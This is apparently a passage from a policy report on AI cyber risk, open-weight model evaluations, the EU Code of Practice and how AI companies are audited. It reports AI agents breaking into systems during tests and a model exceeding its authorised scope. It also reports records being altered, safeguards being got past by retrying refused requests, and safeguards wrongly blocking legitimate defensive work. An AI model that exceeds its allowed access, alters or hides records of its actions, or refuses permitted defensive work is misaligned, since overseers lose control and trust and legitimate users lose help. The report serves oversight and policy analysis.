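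Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's abilities, because they had limited training data and used simple tools. This matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because attackers can apply later improvements in tools or surrounding software to an open model even years after its release. An open model's safety margin therefore has to last as long as the model is worth using, not just until the next test.

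In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government institutes, assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3 before its developer had published the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model on cyber tasks, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5.

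The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directed it and gave it network access. AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview in April. However, models of very different ability can fit that description, and the institutes also judged Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital.

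With only eleven days between launch and publication, outsiders have little time to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but developers can start earlier. Meta says it evaluated the original, closed Muse Spark before and after applying protections. The scores without protections are a better guide to the risk of an open version, but they would not reflect anything an attacker could add through further training.

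### Four to seven months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI gave two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same cyber tests as earlier closed models and looked for the closed model with the most similar score to each. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

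| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 isolated cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models on cyber tasks when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on The Last Ones must be longer than 7 months.

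The true gap may also be somewhat shorter than AISI measured, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The models' safeguards hardly slowed the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far.

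AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. The lag also means that monitoring closed models can give advance warning. When Anthropic sees how attackers use a Claude model, it learns what people try to do with that level of ability. If open models reach the same level a few months later, other attackers can use the same methods, and no one can ban them. For example, less well-equipped groups might use open models to do what GTG-20006 did and rebuild their malware automatically.

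Part of the lead time passes before anyone is warned. It starts when a closed model is released, but attackers then need time to misuse the model and investigators need time to notice. Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign two months after detecting it, and that delay alone would use up half of a four-month lead.

Defenders then have to repair their systems, and they may already have more work than they can manage. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws made public in October 2026 and cites a report that incident responders were under strain.

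The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and AISI warns against extending it to other abilities. In biology, closed-model developers see few cases that could serve as a warning. The modified gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, but one comparison on written tests doesn't establish a regular lag between closed and open models.

Even for cyberattacks, the lag between open and closed models could change. AISI's comparison does not show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models whose abilities jumped in April 2026.

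### Finding misuse without the developer's records

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, observes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This may be partly because the companies that run closed models can record how people use them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover the use of Claude for risky biology partly because it runs the model itself.

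Investigators without a developer's records can still examine what attackers leave behind. In the case that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026, analysts recognised AI's contribution from the attack code, a script that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. They did not name the model, which could have been open or closed, but they didn't need to know which model it was to help the tool's maker deal with the flaw.

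The same report describes malware that Russia-linked groups used against Ukrainian organisations. One program, CANFAIL, contained comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. Another, LONGSTREAM, needlessly checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google's analysts concluded that an AI model had written this filler to disguise the harmful parts. An attacker can delete comments, so clues like those in CANFAIL may become rarer.

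When anyone can download a model, it's harder to identify which model attackers used. Transformer reported that the security company CrowdStrike suspected attackers of using Llama 2 to hack a North American financial firm in 2023. The developer of a closed model could have searched its accounts for matching requests, but Meta had no records of requests to copies of Llama 2 running on other people's machines.

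Hosting companies may hold some of the missing evidence. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer to run. TechCentral.ie lists Google, Amazon, Hugging Face and Nebius among the companies that offer it. A host can keep payment details and records of computing use, and can close an account. But Arab48 reports that Meta also adapted the model to run on two high-end Mac Studio desktop computers, and an attacker who runs it that way leaves no hosting records. RUSI argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely.

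Victims, security companies and hosts can also pool their evidence. A victim's incident responders might find a malicious file, and a host might recognise the address it contacts. Other organisations can then block the file and the address, whichever model the attacker used.

These methods work best for cyberattacks, which are frequent and leave digital traces. They mostly reveal attacks that have reached a target, while records of how people use a closed model can also reveal plans and failed attempts. Losing those records is more serious in biology, because there may be no victim to examine until a weapon has been used. Investigators would have to look for other signs, such as suspicious orders of DNA or equipment.

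### A decision that cannot be reversed

AISI says that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. A closed-model developer that underestimates a model can add safeguards or withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Anthropic executive Guillaume Princen said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic competes with these models, but that doesn't affect the point about reversibility.

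The same features help legitimate users. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to an AI company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model while the hospital depends on it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

Open-weight models also helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It used them because safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its attempts to analyse the break-in as an attack and blocked them, CBS News reports. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged policymakers not to ban open weights. Developers could meet part of that need by giving vetted defenders access to closed models, but Hugging Face needed help during an attack and had no time to apply for access.

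In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate limits on closed ones. AISI's results only partly support this. In July, the best open model AISI had tested matched closed models from the previous November and February, but did not match Mythos Preview. Limits on Mythos therefore still kept some abilities from attackers, though perhaps only for months.

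An open model that only equals GLM-5.2 at hacking adds little risk, because people can already download GLM-5.2. The first open model to equal Mythos Preview could add a great deal. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models because a developer can do so little after release. They also warned that small increases over several open releases could add up to a High or Critical level. To guard against this, a developer also needs a fixed limit on the abilities it will release, whatever its competitors have already published.

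## Who must do each part, and who checks?

Until August 2025, AI developers mostly decided for themselves how to assess a model and how much to reveal. The European Union and three American states have since made parts of the work compulsory, though some of these requirements have not yet taken effect. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives the fullest official description of how the parts fit together. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk.

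Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

### From outside information to monitoring

The company starts by writing scenarios in which the model could contribute to each risk (Measure 2.2). It then analyses the risk under five further measures, which can overlap.

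| Measure | What the company does | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Model-independent information | Studies past incidents, interviews experts and looks at what rival models can do | The design of the tests |
| 3.2 Model evaluations | Tests what the model can do and tends to do, including by red teaming | The risk model and the estimate |
| 3.3 Risk modelling | Works out the routes by which the model could lead to harm | The estimate |
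| 3.4 Risk estimation | Estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be | The decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| 3.5 Post-market monitoring | Watches the model after release | A new assessment, if the old one no longer holds |

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model would help ransomware gangs attack hospitals. Its staff learn from past cases that many gangs get into a hospital's network but set off an alarm before they can encrypt anything, so they test the model on a network with working alarms. They estimate the added harm by combining the result with the scenario, including the number of gangs and what an attack costs a hospital. After release, monitoring staff notice that gangs mainly use the model to choose victims, a step the analysts had left out. The analysts then have to revise the scenario and perhaps the tests.

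The scenario also determines how skilled the testers must be, because Appendix 3.2 requires them to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario. That is realistic if the attackers are amateurs but may be impossible if they are a state agency.

Under Measure 3.4, a company can express its risk estimate in numbers or as a single word such as "moderate". It doesn't have to use that estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, companies must define risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must then justify why staying within those tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case elicitation was weak or attackers get around safeguards. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, because capability thresholds guide the decision but the company has to connect them to risk.

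The Code has no measure dedicated to threat intelligence, but several measures mention parts of it, such as searching public sources (Measure 3.1), watching known malware and online forums (Measure 3.5), and reviewing police and media reports (Measure 9.1). Companies must investigate serious incidents, but they have no separate duty to find out who is behind a suspicious account. The investigations that exposed GTG-1002 and the romance scammers therefore went further than the Code clearly requires.

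### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and they can't depend on the company for money or management. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

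A company does not need outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk, and the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out.

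This exception spares companies from paying for outside tests of every minor model. But it relies heavily on benchmarks of ability. A simple benchmark would probably miss a problem like the one that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The condition about other known differences helps only if the company has looked for them.

The other exception applies if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It can then proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code doesn't specify how much. A company that offers evaluators poor terms may attract few applicants, but the company must justify its use of either exception in its Model Report, the document it gives the EU's AI Office about each model (Measure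 7.4), so officials can challenge a search they consider inadequate.

### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code, which is voluntary, or by another method, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code.

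PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that companies that sign and follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that skips outside testing without a valid exception breaks its commitment, but the Commission would still have to show that it had breached the Act before fining it.

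The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

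The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and infrastructure for an official evaluation, including every level of access the company's own staff have. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. By that standard, the firms that tested GPT-6 Astra would face questions about their long-standing relationships with OpenAI. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

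### Requests for information, but no fine

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Officials also sent guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

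Companies can face fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. By late November 2026, there were no public reports of a fine or formal proceedings against a provider of general-purpose models.

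OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating them over break-ins by their agents during tests that year. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

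Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act exempts research, so the Commission has no authority over testing. If they are right, the law would not cover the most serious incidents of 2026, although under the Code companies should manage risks during development as well as after release. The argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. A court might have to decide whether testing a released model counts as research.

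The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its models on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. But Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, and the company discovered it only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Because the five days don't begin until the company knows of its model's involvement, the deadline is useful only if monitoring works.

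The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers it gets. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

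### State laws and companies' own promises

California's SB 53 relies more on what companies have promised. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and must report serious incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The EU's maximum fine is far higher for a large company. One with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million.

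New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws cover the five activities unevenly. They cover threat modelling, capability tests and red teaming mainly through the company's framework, so its duties depend largely on what it has written there. Companies use monitoring and threat intelligence to prepare incident reports, but they can keep misuse private if it never becomes a reportable incident. An auditor could check all five activities if they see the work itself as well as the policy.

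A law that holds companies to their frameworks is hard to enforce if the frameworks are vague. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that most were vague. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

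| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including threat modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment, including monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The area that includes threat modelling had the lowest median. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The area that includes monitoring had a slightly higher median of 21%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which leaves a regulator with little to enforce.

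Low scores don't prove that the companies' work was poor. The researchers assessed what companies promised in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by one of the researchers, so it reflects their view of good risk management. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which replaced its framework in February 2026.

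### What outsiders cannot rerun

An outside team with access to a model can repeat a capability test and see whether it gets a similar score. It can also try a reported jailbreak, at least until the company fixes it. But it can't repeat an investigation into a banned account, because the evidence is a record of what particular people did, and the company holds that record. When Anthropic reports that it banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, readers can't check whether the accounts were malicious or how many similar ones Anthropic missed.

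Companies have good reasons for keeping such records private. Detectors mostly scan the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, and those conversations may include medical or business secrets. Publishing the signs that gave an attacker away would help the next one hide. A detailed report can also warn suspects before the police act, and in biology the flagged text may itself be dangerous. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, such as when its detectors missed an attacker for months, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind it.

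These reasons justify withholding records from the public more than from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Yet even the AI Office gets better evidence about tests than about misuse. Under Measure 7.3, each Model Report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. The Code has no similar rule for flagged conversations. Under Measure 9.2, companies need to report patterns found through monitoring only if the patterns may be connected to a serious incident.

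The Commission's rules for its own evaluations have a similar gap, because they list many kinds of access to the model but don't mention customers' conversations. The Commission could try to get monitoring records through a request for information, if it can show that it needs them to check compliance. The public sees less than the regulator, because the AI Office receives the Model Report with almost nothing removed (Measure 7.7), while the company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk (Measure 10.2).

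Measure 3.5 makes it easier to test released models. It requires companies to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that evaluators lacked a safe way to report jailbreaks. The measure would give them one, but it would not let them see who had already used a jailbreak they reported.

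An auditor could check some of the monitoring without publishing anyone's messages. Suppose the auditor draws 200 alerts at random from those that a company's reviewers dismissed, reads them on the company's premises and agrees with every decision. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the reviewers wrongly dismiss fewer than about 1.5% of alerts (3 ÷ 200). The sample excludes attackers who never triggered an alert. To estimate how many attackers the monitoring misses, the auditor could plant test accounts without warning the monitoring team.

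Evaluators can also keep their tests secret from the company. Under the Code, companies may not store or analyse what external evaluators type into a model without the evaluators' permission, and the Commission can tell a company to switch off any logging that would track its officials' access. These rules stop a company from learning the tests and training its model to pass them. But investigators relied on detailed records to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in July 2026, so evaluators who test hacking agents with the company's logging switched off should keep a full log of their own.

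In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies and President Trump signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

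Embedded evaluators could read misuse logs and investigation files where they are stored, so customers' data would not have to leave the company. METR's short investigation on OpenAI's premises found altered records that the company's own account had not made clear, but left little time to check the results. An evaluator who stayed for a year could check far more, but might come to depend on the company for access and future work. The value of embedding evaluators would depend largely on who pays them, whether they can choose which files to open, and whether they can publish conclusions the company disputes.
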